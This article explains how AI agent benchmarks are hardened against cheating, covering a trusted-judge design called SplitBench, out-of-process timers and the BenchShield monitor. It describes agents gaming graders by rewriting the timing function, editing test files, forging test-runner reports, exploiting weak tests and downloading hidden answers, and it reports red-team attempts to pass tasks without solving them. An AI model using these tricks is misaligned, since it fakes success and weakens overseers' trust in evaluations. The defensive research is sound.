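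Speed tests benefit particularly from a second process. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and an ordinary Python function measures the time. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) explains that code in the same process can alter that function so that every program appears infinitely fast, and suggests moving the timer into a process the agent can't modify. When Zeng and colleagues separated the grading of 53 KernelBench tasks and moved the timer out as well, Opus 5's rate of false passes without hints dropped from 93.1 to 3.1 percent. When it could read the grading code, it still got false passes in 92.5 percent of attempts.

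### A trusted judge for `median`

The strongest design changes what the checker asks for. It no longer asks the sandbox whether the tests passed, only what `median` returned.

1. The judge, a process outside the sandbox, holds the two lists and the values 2 and 2.5.
2. The checker starts a fresh sandbox with the original repository and the candidate's `stats.py`, but without the tests, and sends in `[3, 1, 2]`.
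3. A stored script in the sandbox, called an adapter, loads the candidate, calls `median` and writes down the answer. It contains no expected value.
4. The checker reads the answer and deletes the sandbox.
5. The judge compares the answer with 2. The checker then repeats the procedure in a new sandbox with `[4, 1, 3, 2]`, and the judge compares that answer with 2.5.

The candidate can still take over the adapter, because the adapter has to load it. But this only gives the candidate control over the reply, which it could already influence through its return value. A forged "2 passed" fails because it isn't a number, and for the second list, only a number equal to 2.5 passes.

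The judge has to treat every reply as an attack on itself. For `median`, it could look like this:

```python
import json

def judge(reply: bytes, expected: float) -> str:
    if len(reply) > 100:
        return "fail"            # too long for one number
    try:
        value = json.loads(reply)
    except ValueError:
        return "fail"            # not valid JSON
    if type(value) not in (int, float):
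        return "fail"            # text, a list, true or null
    return "pass" if value == expected else "fail"
```

The checker should enforce the size limit while it reads, by stopping after 101 bytes. With a test log it made sense to keep reading and discard the excess, but a reply that is too long has already failed. The reply is in JSON because loading a `pickle` could run the candidate's code. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly found unsafe `pickle` loading in graders. The type check is strict because `True` equals 1 in Python, so a looser check would accept `true` wherever it expected 1.

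A candidate can break these rules by accident. If the model left a debugging `print` in `median`, the extra text would corrupt an answer sent through standard output. The adapter should therefore write the answer to a separate file.

Larger results need a written description of the permitted fields, with a limit on each. In SplitBench, the reply also never states which test it belongs to. The checker identifies the test from the sandbox it started, so a candidate can't pass off one test's answer as another's. Houlamy and colleagues also forbid the judge to compute an expected value from anything the candidate reports. If the judge relied on the candidate to report which list it had received, for example, the candidate could report a different list along with that list's correct median.

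All this is useless if the checker treats a missing answer as a pass, which graders do surprisingly often. On one DeepSWE task, the original grader passed five attempts whose tests had crashed. A Terminal-Bench task checks the agent's results only if the result files exist, so an attacker passed by producing none. An earlier version of Sandman could report a failed command as successful if the message with its exit status arrived in two pieces. Yan and colleagues can't tell from their records how often this happened. The safest rule for `median` is to start with "fail" and change it to "pass" only when two valid replies have arrived and both are right.

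A hard-coded answer still passes if the two lists are public or the agent has seen them in feedback. To prevent this, the judge can draw new lists from a secret random seed and compute the expected values with its own copy of `statistics.median`. SplitBench gives the agent no feedback. A repair loop needs feedback, but it can use one set of lists for feedback and another for acceptance.

### SplitBench on existing benchmarks

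Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench to test whether this works for real tasks. When the agent stops, SplitBench compares the directories meant for its work with the originals and takes only the changed files, within limits on their number and size. It copies them onto a clean image and builds the project once, before the candidate receives any test input. Each test, or group of related tests, starts from its own copy of the result, without network access. If a task requires only an answer file, the judge reads the file and nothing runs. SplitBench stores all the replies, so anyone with the judge's code and data can recompute a verdict.

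In one DeepSWE task, the agent has to extend a small scripting language called ABS so that `"abcdef"[::2]` yields `"ace"`. The original test file contains the expression, the expected text and the comparison, and runs together with the agent's code. After conversion, the adapter receives the expression and returns the resulting text, and only the judge contains the expected `"ace"`.

Claude Opus 5.5 converted the tasks, and a second agent reviewed each conversion. Conversion succeeded for 180 of 202 tasks: 68 of 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 112 of 113 from DeepSWE. The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices. The reviewer sent back 173 of the 180 at least once and found a security problem in 67, so an unreviewed conversion deserves little trust.

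To check that the converted tasks still graded ordinary work correctly, Houlamy and colleagues had two other models attempt them and ran both the original grader and SplitBench on the same files. The two gave the same result in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7 percent). In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed test files to suit its own code or added tests that didn't compile, and the original grader used those files while SplitBench used the official ones. Another five were the crashed tests that the original grader had passed, and one involved code whose behaviour depended on timing.

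The comparison omits seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because two conversions wrongly rejected symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Even if all seven counted as disagreements, agreement would be 98.2 percent. The comparison also omits five tasks that depend on something a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server.

The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. The 230 is more informative than the zero, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected every attack written against it.

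A separate campaign gave a fairer test. Opus 5.5 tried to pass each converted task without solving it, once with a description of SplitBench's design and once with the task's grading code as well. It never received the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and the others ended as follows:

| Result | Design known | Grading code also known |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
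| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with public answers only | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Finding no flaw in 307 attempts is good evidence but not proof, because even if the attempts were independent, the true rate of finding one could be as high as about 1 percent. Houlamy and colleagues also told the attacker not to try to escape the container or attack the network components, since its safeguards would otherwise have stopped it.

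Fewer informed attacks passed here (25 percent) than in Zeng and colleagues' hardened graders (63 percent), as one would expect from moving the judge outside. But the tasks and the attacking models also differed, and more than half of SplitBench's tasks came from DeepSWE, whose tests proved much harder to fool.

### What the judge can't see

Weak tests account for 47 of the 64 false passes. One task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. The attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. Another task's test scores how similar an image is to the correct one, and it accepted a single pixel. When Houlamy and colleagues gave the 47 submissions to the original graders, 40 also passed there. Weak tests affected 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks but only 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE,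 so the choice of tests matters a great deal even with the best judge.

Twelve passes relied on answers that the attacker remembered or found online. BenchShield contains a similar case, in which an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and converted them to the required format. Another agent did the work honestly and received the same score, because a judge that is given only the final file can't distinguish the two.

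The three faked implementations produced the right values by unintended means. One task was to add certain statistics to a data library, and the submitted code passed the calls to pandas, a library that already has them. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the task. A `median` that calls `statistics.median` is probably what a sensible programmer would write, unless the project has a reason to avoid it.

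The two conversion errors were more mundane. One conversion didn't test the server the agent was supposed to set up, and in the other, a comment in the judge's code revealed the answer. The reviewing agent had approved both conversions, though a careful human reader would have noticed the errors.

### The cost of full separation

Supporters of the simpler designs can argue that a trusted judge takes work that most operators won't do. Ordinary tests mix the call, the expected value and the comparison in one file, and someone has to separate them. This takes a few lines for `median`, but the ABS task, which has 12 tests with 109 inputs, needed about 300 lines of code for the adapter and 259 for the judge. AI agents have made such work easy, but a person should still read the result.

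Some tasks don't fit the design at all. Of the 22 that Houlamy and colleagues couldn't convert, 14 were incompatible with SplitBench itself:

- 5 needed special privileges or changes to system directories
- 4 set a speed target
- 3 asked for a running process
- 2 put their results where SplitBench couldn't collect them

The other 8 failed for practical reasons, such as their size or a reference solution that didn't pass its own tests. A timer in a separate process is probably the best available choice for speed targets.

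Where separation isn't possible, an operator can monitor the run instead. BenchShield, a system by Zheng and colleagues, records which files and data pass between the agent, the tests and the score, and has several model-based auditors examine the doubtful parts. In a test with 144 runs, it reached a verdict on 126 and was correct in about 96 percent of those. It cleared none of the 60 deliberate exploits, but wrongly flagged 3 honest agents as cheating. A detector given only the agent's transcript was correct 36 percent of the time. The full audit costs $5 to $10 per run, which is reasonable for a published benchmark but not for millions of training runs.

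The most important gap concerns regression tests, which check that a patch hasn't broken anything that worked before. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench still accepts the test runner's report for these tests, because a large project may have thousands of them and converting each one would take a lot of work. A candidate can forge that report. It can't pass by forgery alone, since the judge still checks the new feature by its values, but a patch could add the feature, break something else and hide the damage.

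An operator can reduce this risk without converting the whole suite. The regression tests closest to the change, such as those for the other functions in `stats.py`, are worth moving to the judge. The rest can run in a separate sandbox with the operator's test files. If that run reports a failure, the checker can reject the patch, because there is little reason to forge a failure. A reported pass is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the patch caused no visible damage.
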